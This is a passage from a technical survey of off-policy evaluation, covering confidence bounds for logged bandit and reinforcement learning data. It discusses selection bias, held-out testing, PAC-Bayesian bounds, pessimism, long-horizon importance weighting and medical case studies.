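Tuning the bets for a single look at the data removes only some of this waste. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* proves that a closed-form interval related to the betting interval has, in large samples, the same width as Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. For a one-sided bound at $\delta=0.05$, that width is 2.45 standard errors, which a normally distributed average exceeds in 0.7% of logs. This improves on 0.33%, but most of the 5% allowance is still unused.

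### Which interval suits which log

The expansion above gives a rough test for Student's t. The table shows how many records are needed for the actual failure rate to be within 20% of $\delta$.

| $\delta$ for each bound | Records needed | Gamma test, $\gamma^2=2$ | Rare action, $\gamma^2\approx2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $121\,\gamma^2$ | 240 | 240,000 |
| 0.001 | $3{,}200\,\gamma^2$ | 6,400 | 6.4 million |
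| 0.00005 | $11{,}500\,\gamma^2$ | 23,000 | 23 million |

The team would be safer using the largest possible weighted reward divided by the standard deviation than estimating $\gamma$ from the log. The skewness of a sample of $n$ records can never exceed about $\sqrt n$, so a small log makes a very skewed distribution look less skewed than it is. The ratio is an upper limit on $\gamma$ when the largest weighted reward is far above the average. For the rare action it is about 45, which is the correct value of $\gamma$.

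If a log passes this test at $\delta=0.05$ and the team is judging one policy that it could quickly withdraw, an approximate interval is the better choice because it needs less than half the data and its error rate is close to the stated one. The bootstrap is reasonable in the same conditions and corrects for mild skewness. With fewer records, a t-based lower limit is still defensible if the weighted rewards are clearly right-skewed, but the team should treat 5% as a rough figure. It should not use the matching upper limit, or use either method on left-skewed data.

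Thomas and colleagues also defend approximate intervals on the grounds that every method assumes the future resembles the past. If that assumption is doubtful, the small error from using a normal approximation may matter less. This argument is persuasive at $\delta=0.05$ with a large log, but less so at $\delta=0.00005$, where the approximation may be off by a large factor. Doubt about whether the future resembles the past is also no reason to accept the approximation's error.

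Finite-sample bounds are the better choice when $\delta$ is small, when there are many candidates, or when a failed launch would do lasting harm. They also need proportionally less extra data as $\delta$ falls. A sub-Gaussian bound needs 2.2 times as much data as the normal approximation at $\delta=0.05$, but only 1.3 times as much at $\delta=0.00005$. Among finite-sample bounds, a betting bound suits a team that does not know the largest weight, and it is the only kind discussed here that lets the team use the results to decide when to stop.

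When the skewness is extreme and the log is small, as in the 500-record log of the rare action, no interval helps much. The team needs a larger log, or a behaviour policy that takes the action more often.

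## What if the same data are used to choose the policy?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the team fixed the policy before looking at the log. But teams often use the log to choose the policy, either by training one on it or by keeping the best of several candidates. The bound on that policy can then be false far more often than $\delta$ allows.

In an extreme case, a site shows each of two advertisements with probability 1/2, and visitors click half the time whichever one they see, so every policy has value 0.5. No two visitors have the same context. After 10,000 records, an engineer builds a policy from the log. For a visitor who clicked, it shows the same advertisement again, and for a visitor who didn't, it shows the other one.

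Every record with a click now has weight 2 and every other record has weight 0. About 5,000 visitors clicked, so the importance-weighted estimate is about 1. Hoeffding's margin at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.024, so the lower bound is about 0.98, although the policy's true value is 0.5. Almost every log would lead to the same error. The usual checks don't detect it, because the weights average about 1 and the effective sample size is about 5,000.

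Hoeffding's inequality is still correct. For each fixed policy, at most 5% of the possible logs give a false bound. But different policies have different bad logs, and the engineer built a policy for which this log is a bad one. Write $L(\pi)$ for the lower bound on policy $\pi$. The inequality gives the first of these statements, and a search over policies needs the second:

$$\text{for every }\pi:\quad P\big(L(\pi)\le v(\pi)\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

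$$P\big(L(\pi)\le v(\pi)\text{ for every }\pi\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

*Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap the fundamental theoretical limitation of using evaluation bounds to learn a policy. The gap appears even with two candidates. If a team tests both on the same log and deploys one that passes, its chance of a mistake can be as high as $2\delta$.

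### Testing on records that the search did not use

The simplest remedy is to split the log, search for a policy in one part, and compute the bound from the other. Because the records are independent, the test records don't influence which policy the search proposes, and any of the earlier bounds applies with the number of test records in place of $n$. If four fifths of the log is used for the test, the main term of the margin widens by about 12%, however many policies the search considered.

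The other drawback is that the search has fewer records to learn from. The test part can also be used for only one test at the full $\delta$, because a team that tests another candidate after the first one fails is searching over the test records too.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues build an algorithm on this split. The user chooses a failure probability $\delta$ and a minimum value $v_0$, such as the current policy's value. The algorithm puts one fifth of the histories into a training set and the rest into a test set. For each policy it considers, it uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give. If this prediction is at least $v_0$, the policy's score is its self-normalised estimate. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. The highest-scoring policy becomes the candidate.

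The algorithm then uses the test set once, to compute the candidate's lower bound. If the bound is at least $v_0$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which means only that this candidate failed the test, and a better policy may well exist.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with a value below $v_0$ is at most $\delta$, assuming only that the environment keeps behaving as it did when the data were collected. The version that uses capping and the empirical Bernstein bound is safe. The versions that use Student's t or the bootstrap are "semi-safe", because they would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true, such as that the average is normally distributed.

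A safe algorithm's $\delta$ limits the probability of returning a bad policy across all logs, including those for which it returns none, so the proportion of bad policies among those it returns can exceed $\delta$. If it returns a policy for 10% of logs and $\delta=0.05$, up to half of those policies could be worse than $v_0$.

With few histories, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. A second version therefore considers only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and chooses the proportions by cross-validation. In an equal mixture, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. In the mountain-car problem, this restriction reduced the number of histories the safe algorithm needed to improve the policy from 900 to 400.

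### The gridworld and marketing results

In the other experiments, Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly. After each batch of histories, it searched for a new policy, then used the best policy accepted so far to generate the next batch. In the gridworld, a program had to cross a 4 × 4 grid in as few steps as possible, starting from a decent handcrafted policy. The marketing test used a simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data.

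All versions improved on the initial policies. The bootstrap needed the fewest histories, sometimes as few as 50, and the concentration bound needed the most. In the gridworld and marketing tests, no version accepted a policy worse than the initial one. In mountain car, the error rate stayed below 0.6%; the permitted rate was 5%.

These error rates are weaker evidence for the guarantee than they look. The marketing curves average only ten runs, and a method with a true error rate of 5% would make no errors in ten runs about 60% of the time. More importantly, the experiments used a variant that reuses old test records in later tests. Those records have already influenced which policy collected the next batch, and so which candidates came later. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect the concentration bound to be conservative enough to outweigh it. Their original version avoids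 the problem by emptying the test set whenever it accepts a policy.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee, which applies to each test separately. Over $k$ tests, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy is at most $k\delta$ by the union bound. (The paper gives $2\delta$ for any $k$, apparently by mistake.) The gridworld runs covered 1,400 histories in batches of 100, so there were 14 tests and the bound was 0.7 at $\delta = 0.05$.

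### Comparing a candidate with the current policy

Thomas and colleagues set $v_0$ to an estimate of the initial policy's value and treated it as known. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, allow for error in both values. Their algorithm deploys a new policy $\pi$ in place of the current one, $\pi_d$, only when the new policy's lower bound reaches the current policy's upper bound $U(\pi_d)$. If both bounds are true, then

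$$v(\pi)\ge L(\pi)\ge U(\pi_d)\ge v(\pi_d),$$

so the new policy is at least as good. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, and the decision is therefore right with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

The rule is sound for a policy fixed in advance, but the algorithm trains the new policy on every record as it arrives and then computes both bounds from the same records. The proof does not cover this case because it uses a bound for fixed policies. The policy that the engineer built from the clicks would pass, with a lower bound of 0.98 against an upper bound of about 0.51, although it is no better than the current policy. A valid version would compute the bounds from records kept out of training and divide $\delta$ among the checks.

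Two separate bounds can also require much more data than a direct bound on the improvement. When the current policy produced the log, $(W-1)R$ has expectation $v(\pi)-v(\pi_d)$, so a team can bound the improvement directly, as gated deployment does. Suppose the current policy shows two advertisements equally often, visitors click them 30% and 10% of the time, and the new policy shows the better one with probability 0.6, for an improvement of 0.02. With empirical Bernstein and a total failure probability of 0.05, two separate bounds need about 18,000 records to establish that the new policy is better. A direct bound needs about 400, because most of the variation in clicks affects both policies alike and cancels in the difference.

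### Bounds that hold for every policy at once

A team that doesn't want to split its log can make the bounds for all candidate policies hold at once. For $m$ policies listed in advance, the union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(m/\delta)$. At $\delta=0.05$, a sub-Gaussian margin is 82% wider for a thousand candidates than for one. With three or more candidates, using a fifth of the log to choose the policy and the rest to compute its bound gives a narrower margin, but the union bound lets the team use every record to choose.

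The union bound becomes too loose to be useful when the policies have many adjustable parameters. A policy with 1,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of $2^{32000}$ possible policies. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22,000, compared with 3 for $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the margin would be 86 times as wide.

PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") penalise each policy according to how far it is from a starting point that the team chose in advance. They apply to randomised policies. Let $f$ be a rule that assigns one action to each context, and let $Q$ be a probability distribution over such rules. Drawing a new rule from $Q$ for every visitor gives a policy $\pi_Q$, which takes action $a$ in context $x$ with the probability that $f(x)=a$. Sakhi and colleagues note that any policy can be written this way.

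The team fixes one distribution, $P$, before it sees the log. The distance of $Q$ from $P$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\Big],$$

which is 0 when the two are equal. McAllester's bound of 1998, which Aouali and colleagues use to introduce the method, is for ordinary averages of quantities between 0 and 1. It resembles Hoeffding's inequality, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ replaced by $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$.

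For logged data, we can get such a bound from the gambling argument behind logarithmic smoothing. Take one gambler for each rule $f$, who bets against that rule's true value. Her fortune after $n$ records is

$$M_f=\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{1+\lambda W_i^fR_i}{1+\lambda v(f)},$$

where $W_i^f$ is the weight of record $i$ under rule $f$. Each $M_f$ has expectation 1. If the gamblers divide an initial fortune of 1 in the proportions given by $P$, their combined fortune $\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}[M_f]$ also has expectation 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The logarithm is concave, so for any $Q$

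$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}[M_f]\ge\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[\ln M_f]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Substituting $M_f$ and using $\ln(1+\lambda v)\le\lambda v$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$ at once,

$$v(\pi_Q)\ge\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi_Q(A_i\mid X_i)}{\lambda}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\lambda R_i}{\pi_b(A_i\mid X_i)}\Big)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

This is slightly looser than the bound that Sakhi and colleagues prove. The team may choose $Q$ after studying the log, because these bounds all hold unless the combined fortune exceeds $1/\delta$. If $P$ gives equal shares to $m$ rules and $Q$ picks one of them, the divergence is $\ln m$, which loosens the bound as much as a union bound over the $m$ rules would.

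| Remedy | Change in the formula | Policies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | $n$ becomes the number of test records | the one candidate found in the other records |
| Union bound | $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(m/\delta)$ | $m$ policies listed in advance |
| PAC-Bayesian bound | $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)$ | every randomised policy |

The divergence can be small even when there are many parameters. If $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions over the parameters, with the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction and centres $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$, it equals $\lVert\mu_Q-\mu_P\rVert^2/(2s^2)$. Moving the centre by ten standard deviations therefore gives a divergence of 50, whether there are ten parameters or a million. That is still large for a small log. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, it raises the subtracted term from 0.03 to 0.53 for 10,000 records,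 and from 0.003 to 0.053 for a million.

Teams usually centre $P$ on the behaviour policy, which they know before the log exists. Maximising the bound then favours policies close to the behaviour policy.

The formula also shrinks some records that need no correction, because it smooths $1/\pi_b$ rather than the whole weight. If both policies choose evenly among 1,000 actions, every weight is 1, but with $\lambda=0.01$ a reward of 1 counts as only 0.24. Ordinary logarithmic smoothing would count it as 0.995.

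Sakhi and colleagues trained policies by maximising such bounds in 200 scenarios built from four classification datasets. They used a single log both to train each policy and to compute its guarantee, without a test set. They measured improvement as a share of the gap between the behaviour policy's average reward and a perfect score. On average, their bound guaranteed 26% of the possible improvement, and the trained policies achieved 37%.

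Aouali and colleagues prove a more general PAC-Bayesian bound that works with several ways of shrinking the weights. On two image datasets, policies trained with it beat those trained with three earlier bounds for the same capped weights, except when the behaviour policy was close to uniformly random.

### Pessimism

If all the lower bounds hold at once, a team can simply choose the policy with the highest one. This is pessimism, and it limits the team's regret, which is the best candidate's value minus the chosen one's. Let $\pi^*$ be the best candidate and $\hat\pi$ the chosen one, and suppose that the lower bound for each policy $\pi$ is at most $\Delta(\pi)$ below its true value. Then

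$$v(\hat\pi)\ge L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi^*)\ge v(\pi^*)-\Delta(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because the bound is true, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound. The regret is at most $\Delta(\pi^*)$, so only the best policy's bound has to be tight for the regret to be small. If the bound is an estimate minus a margin $B(\pi)$, and no estimate is wrong by more than its margin, then $\Delta(\pi^*)$ is at most $2B(\pi^*)$.

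Choosing the policy with the highest estimate gives no such protection. The same reasoning bounds its regret only by $B(\pi^*)+B(\hat\pi)$, and the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ often has a very large margin $B(\hat\pi)$.

Suppose a team must choose between the 20 rare-action candidates from earlier, which all have value 0.5, and a better candidate that always shows an advertisement which the behaviour policy chose 49% of the time and visitors click 65% of the time. Without smoothing, a single success in a log of 500 records gives a rare-action candidate an estimate of 2, so a team that picks the highest estimate chooses a rare-action candidate in over 99% of logs. With logarithmic smoothing and $\lambda=0.1$, the better candidate's estimate is typically 0.59, and each success adds only 0.09 to a rare-action candidate's estimate. The team would then choose a rare-action candidate in about one log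 in a million.

For logarithmic smoothing, the amount subtracted from each estimate is the same for every candidate, so the highest smoothed estimate also has the highest lower bound. Sakhi and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most

$$\lambda S_\lambda(\pi^*)+\frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

where $S_\lambda$ is the smoothed second moment of the weighted rewards defined earlier. The other $m-1$ candidates enter only through the logarithm. Adding candidates that the log says little about therefore costs almost nothing.

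The argument works for any policy in the list, not just the best. If the current policy produced the log and is one of the candidates, its weights are all 1 and its bound is usually tight, so the pessimistic choice cannot be much worse than the current policy. But if the best policy relies on actions that the log seldom contains, $\Delta(\pi^*)$ is large and the guarantee only loosely limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one.

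Margins that are too large also distort the choice. Suppose one policy has an estimate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.6, and another has an estimate of 0, because it never earned a reward in the log, and a margin of 0.02. Their lower bounds are −0.1 and −0.02, so selecting the policy with the highest lower bound favors the one with no recorded success. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn about this kind of outcome. Their implicit-exploration method avoids it because a policy without observed rewards scores 0 and any policy with observed rewards scores higher.

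Swaminathan and Joachims proposed an early form of pessimism, counterfactual risk minimisation, in 2015. It trains a policy to maximise its truncated estimate minus a multiple of the estimated standard error. This penalty comes from an empirical Bernstein bound for a whole class of policies, but the method drops the bound's term for the size of the class and leaves the multiple to be tuned. The result is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound, and a team would still need to test the policy separately before deploying it.

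### Bounds that use the variance

A second moment can be large even when the variance is small. If both policies are the same and 99% of visits earn a reward, the second moment is 0.99 and the variance is 0.0099, so a margin based on the variance is ten times narrower. In 2025, Ryu and colleagues obtained a guarantee based on the variance, called a "second-order" guarantee, by choosing the policy with the highest betting-based lower bound. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, that policy's regret is at most the earlier limit on the betting bound's shortfall, computed for the best policy and with $\delta/m$ in place of $\delta$.

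The betting bound is hard to maximise over a large class of policies, so Ryu and colleagues propose training with "freezing", a version of logarithmic smoothing that ignores any record whose weighted reward exceeds $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a weighted reward of 99 contributes $\ln(1.99)$, or 0.69, and one of 101 contributes nothing. Freezing adds bias but reduces variance, and in their experiments it consistently improved on logarithmic smoothing when data were scarce.

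They tested selection on three classification datasets with a million examples each. They trained 48 policies, using six training methods with eight settings each, and then chose among them using three kinds of lower bound. The table gives the improvement, in per cent, over a policy trained on the plain importance-weighted estimate, averaged over 50 runs.

| Dataset | Data used | Logarithmic smoothing | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
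|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 1% | 34.9 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| SatImage | 1% | 30.9 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| JPVowel | 1% | 40.6 | 44.6 | 44.5 |
| PenDigits | all | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| SatImage | all | 17.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| JPVowel | all | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Betting was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best in every case, including three that used 10% of the data. But its lead over empirical Bernstein was small, so the better guarantee made only a modest difference to the policies chosen.

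### Choosing among three policies

Kuzborskij and colleagues compared choosing a policy by its lower bound with choosing it by its estimate. The behaviour policy preferred the wrong label for two of the classes. Of the three candidate policies, one was ideal by construction and the other two came from maximising the importance-weighted and self-normalised estimates. The team set $\delta=0.01$ for most datasets, divided it among the candidates, and measured the chosen policy's average reward on separate data over ten trials.

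| Selection by | 5,000 synthetic records | 20,000 synthetic records | Letter dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efron–Stein lower bound (self-normalised) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.896 | 0.951 | 0.63 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.24 |
| Lower bound with shrunken weights | 0.710 | 0.900 | 0.90 |
| Doubly robust lower bound | no selection | 0.941 | 0.91 |
| Chebyshev lower bound | no selection | no selection | 0.90 |

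Selecting policies by the Efron–Stein bound found the best one in every synthetic trial, and on the Letter dataset it yielded far more reward than selecting by the doubly robust estimate or empirical likelihood. Empirical likelihood also gives a lower bound, though an approximate one, so its poor results suggest that subtracting a margin is not enough if the bound varies too much from log to log.

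Selecting a policy by a loose lower bound can work less well than selecting by an estimate. With 5,000 synthetic records, selecting by the lower bound with shrunken weights earned 0.710, compared with 0.896 for the doubly robust estimate. Two other bounds were never above 0 and so could not select anything. The difference in earnings is uncertain because the spread over the ten trials was 0.443 for the lower bound and 0.187 for the estimate. The failures to select are firmer evidence, since the Chebyshev bound still selected nothing with 20,000 synthetic records and was of no use on seven of the eight real datasets.

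The choice of bound mattered less on the larger real datasets. On Letter, with 20,000 examples, all four lower bounds led to nearly the same reward. On the largest dataset, kropt, with 28,056 examples, even the doubly robust estimate matched the best bounds, with a reward of 0.91.

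## What changes when a policy makes many decisions in a row?

When a policy makes $T$ decisions in each history, the weight of the history is a product of $T$ single-decision weights:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid S_t)},$$

where the state $S_t$ is what the policy knows at step $t$. Suppose there are two actions at every step. The behaviour policy picks each half the time, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9. Then $\rho_t$ is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and its second moment is $(1.8^2+0.2^2)/2=1.64$. The steps are independent, so the second moment of the whole weight is $I_2=1.64^T$.

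| Decisions per history | $I_2$ | Largest weight | Histories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.8 | 980 |
| 10 | 141 | 357 | 84,000 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 127,000 | 12 million |
| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5.8 × 10¹² | 33 trillion |

The last column gives the number of histories that the sub-Gaussian bound requires for an error below 0.1 at $\delta=0.05$, with $I_2$ in place of the variance. Exponential concentration makes this number grow slowly as $\delta$ shrinks, but it doesn't slow the growth with the horizon. Making $\delta$ a thousand times smaller multiplies the requirement by 3.3, while adding three decisions to each history multiplies it by 4.4.

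Most logged histories in this example contribute almost nothing to the estimate. A typical logged history of 20 decisions contains ten of each action and has a weight of about 0.00004. The target policy would pick the first action at least 18 times in 68% of its histories, but only one logged history in 5,000 has that many.

A deterministic target policy makes this worse. A history then keeps a non-zero weight only if every logged action matches the one the target policy would have taken (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). If the logging policy picks between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 decisions, about one history in a million will match.

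### Two sets of patient records

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common test case for treatment policies. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports the effective sample size for several policies on 500 held-out patient histories. One policy, trained by reinforcement learning, had an effective sample size of 1.0, even with each step's weight capped at 20. One patient carried 499.9 of the total weight of 500, so a self-normalised estimate would have been almost equal to that patient's outcome. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 intensive-care admissions.

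An interval around such an estimate has the same problems. The developers of the AI Clinician, a well-known system for recommending sepsis treatment, wrote in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that their self-normalised estimate may be biased and that the bootstrap interval may therefore be biased too.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, found an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, which the horizon alone can't explain. That single weight raises the average above 20 billion, while correct weights have an expected average of 1. By Markov's inequality, correct weights would produce such a large average less than once in 20 billion logs. A team can only estimate the doctors' treatment probabilities from such records, and the estimates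 were presumably wrong for some patients.

### Weighting each reward separately

A decision cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the reward at step $t$ needs only the weights up to step $t$:

$$\hat v_{\mathrm{step}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_{i,k}\Big)R_{i,t}.$$

This per-step estimate is still unbiased under overlap. If rewards are non-negative, each history contributes one non-negative number with expectation $v$, so capping, logarithmic smoothing and betting all give finite-sample lower bounds. The method uses no fitted function that could be wrong. But it helps only if some rewards arrive early, and in medicine the only reward is often whether the patient survived.

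A doubly robust estimate also uses predictions. Let $\hat q(s,a)$ predict the reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat v(s)$ be its average over the target policy's actions. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* works backwards from the end of each history, starting from $\hat V_{T+1}=0$:

$$\hat V_t=\hat v(S_t)+\rho_t\big(R_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(S_t,A_t)\big).$$

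At each step, the estimator treats the rest of the history as the reward of a single decision and corrects the prediction of that reward. If the team knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and fits the predictions on other histories, bad predictions increase the variance but cause no bias. Finite-sample intervals are therefore possible, but the paper describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations in its experiments.

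The table compares the variance of each method's estimate from one history, using the two policies above. In this example, each decision earns $1/T$ or 0 with equal probability, whatever the action, so the true value is 0.5.

| Method | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting the whole return | 5,200 | 14 billion |
| Per-step weighting | 160 | 73 million |
| Doubly robust, perfect predictions | 32 | 14 million |
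| Weighting by state visits, exact weights | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Per-step weighting and doubly robust estimation greatly reduce variance, but the variance of both still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Even if the average reward is predicted perfectly, individual rewards are still noisy, and the product of the weights amplifies that noise.

Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance further by accepting some bias. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they self-normalise the weights in the doubly robust estimate, then blend the result with a purely model-based estimate. In their simulations, the blend often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods, but they guarantee only that it is consistent.

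### Weighting states instead of histories

The last row of the table relies on the Markov assumption, which says that the current state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. The route to a state then no longer matters, only how often each policy gets there. A single ratio can replace the product:

$$\tau(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},\qquad v=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\tau(S,A)\,R\big],$$

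where $d^D$ is the frequency of a state and action in the log and $d^\pi$ is their frequency under the target policy. In the example there is only one state, so $\tau$ is just the weight of a single decision.

In real problems $\tau$ is unknown. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates it from the condition that the target policy must visit a state as often as it starts or arrives there. (Later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and the total is rescaled to the range of a single reward.) When there are too many states to check individually, the method checks this condition only for a chosen set of features. It then applies the empirical-likelihood idea, reweighting the logged transitions slightly and keeping the lowest and highest values that result. It doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

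Like other empirical-likelihood intervals, this one reaches its stated coverage only as the sample size goes to infinity, although the paper adds a finite-sample analysis. The theory also assumes that transitions are independent, but consecutive steps of one history are not. Dai and colleagues say the theory can be extended to processes in which dependence on the past fades quickly.

A poor choice of features is more dangerous for a lower bound. Checking fewer conditions allows more candidates for $\tau$, and the method takes the highest value among them, so the error is always upward. This error can be up to twice the largest error of the best approximation to the value function that these features allow. More data don't remove it, and the interval narrows around a number that is too high.

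### Confidence sets for the value function

Another approach is to find out which value functions are compatible with the log. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the discounted total reward that the target policy would earn on average after action $a$ in state $s$. The true $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that $Q(s,a)$ equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $Q$ at the next step. For the true function, the errors

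$$e_i=R_i+\gamma Q(S_i',A_i')-Q(S_i,A_i)$$

therefore average zero in every state. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, test this with

$$\hat L(Q)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}e_i\,K(x_i,x_j)\,e_j,$$

where $n$ now counts transitions, $x_i$ is the state and action of transition $i$, and the kernel $K$ measures similarity. Random errors mostly cancel in this sum, while systematic errors in similar situations add up. The method keeps every function in a chosen class for which $\hat L(Q)$ is below a threshold, and reports the lowest and highest values among them.

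This interval has a finite-sample guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality limits how large $\hat L$ can be for the true function, so with high probability the true function passes the test and its value lies in the interval. Only the true function has to pass, so the size of the class does not increase the failure probability. The guarantee holds only if the class contains the true function. The team may notice a violation if no function passes, but some functions can pass even when the true one is missing.

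The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.95$, a kernel no larger than 1 and 10,000 transitions, the paper's general formula gives a threshold of about 62 at $\delta=0.05$. Every constant function between 0 and 20, the full range of possible values, has $\hat L$ of at most 1 and so passes. Lowering the threshold to 1 would take about 38 million transitions. Feng and colleagues report tight intervals in several settings. By this calculation, at ordinary log sizes that tightness must come mostly from restrictions on the function class or from sharper constants.

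Recent theory gives a better idea of what is achievable when the value function is linear in known features. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, use "coverage" to mean a form of overlap. They assume only that the target policy's own value function is linear. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of a standard least-squares method, as a share of the largest possible value, is then of the order of

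$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad H=\frac1{1-\gamma},$$

plus terms that vanish faster as $n$ grows. Here $H$ is the effective horizon, and $C$ measures how well the logged features represent those the target policy would meet. For a given $C$, the data requirement grows with $H^2$ instead of exponentially. However, $C$ can itself be huge, and it depends on quantities that the team doesn't know. The result also applies only above some unspecified sample size, so it explains what the error depends on without giving a bound that a team could compute.

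### Bootstrapping a learned model

A team can also use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of a model-based estimate. Hanna and colleagues resample whole histories, refit the model each time and simulate the target policy in it. In a task where a point must move around cliffs, a model from the wrong class gave a bound that settled at too low a value. That error was conservative, but they warn that a wrong model can equally make the bound too high.

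They also bootstrapped the weighted doubly robust estimate, which doesn't have this permanent bias. Both methods had error rates close to or below the permitted 5%, except with extremely small logs. In small logs, the doubly robust estimate is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. If the target policy is worse than the behaviour policy, the lower bound may therefore be too high, but it should stay below the behaviour policy's value. This makes the method safer for deciding whether to replace the current policy than for estimating how good the new one is.

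*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with few enough states to count every transition. The method builds a model from these counts, runs the behaviour policy in the model to generate new logs, and re-estimates the target policy's value from each log. Unlike resampling whole histories, this works when the original log contains only fragments of histories. The resulting confidence intervals are asymptotically valid.

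In a mild test with ten decisions per history and 100 histories, their 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true value in 93% of logs. Resampling whole histories gave a width of 1.53 and 92%. A harder test used a grid next to a cliff, where each move costs 1 and a fall costs 50:

| Histories | Resampling histories: coverage | Width | Generating from a model: coverage | Width |
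|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 944 | 72% | 687 |
| 100 | 99% | 67 | 86% | 96 |
| 200 | 94% | 5.6 | 88% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 93% | 3.5 | 95% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulated logs, so differences of a few points mean little, but 72% is far below the nominal 95%. With 100 histories, Wang and colleagues' 95% interval was wider on average than the alternative and contained the true value less often, although they describe their intervals as much shorter in this test. A likely reason is that a transition missing from the log has probability zero in the model, so every generated log lacks it too. With 500 histories or more, the two methods are practically the same.

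### Longer histories or more of them?

Under the Markov assumption every transition carries information, so a few very long histories might seem as good as many short ones. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out a catch in an earlier guarantee by Hao and colleagues. Its error bound shrinks with the total number of transitions, but the guarantee also requires enough independent histories. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the number of histories $n$ must satisfy

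$$n\ \ge\ \frac{s^2\ln(d^2/\delta)}{c^2},$$

where $s$ of the $d$ features matter and $c$ measures how well the log represents them. The length of the histories does not appear. With 20 patients, a team can follow each of them for years and the error bound will keep shrinking, but the smallest $\delta$ for which the guarantee holds stays the same.

For example, if one patient in ten never responds to treatment, a log of 20 patients has a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of containing no such patient. Longer records for each patient make the estimate more precise for the patients in the log, but do not reduce that 12%.

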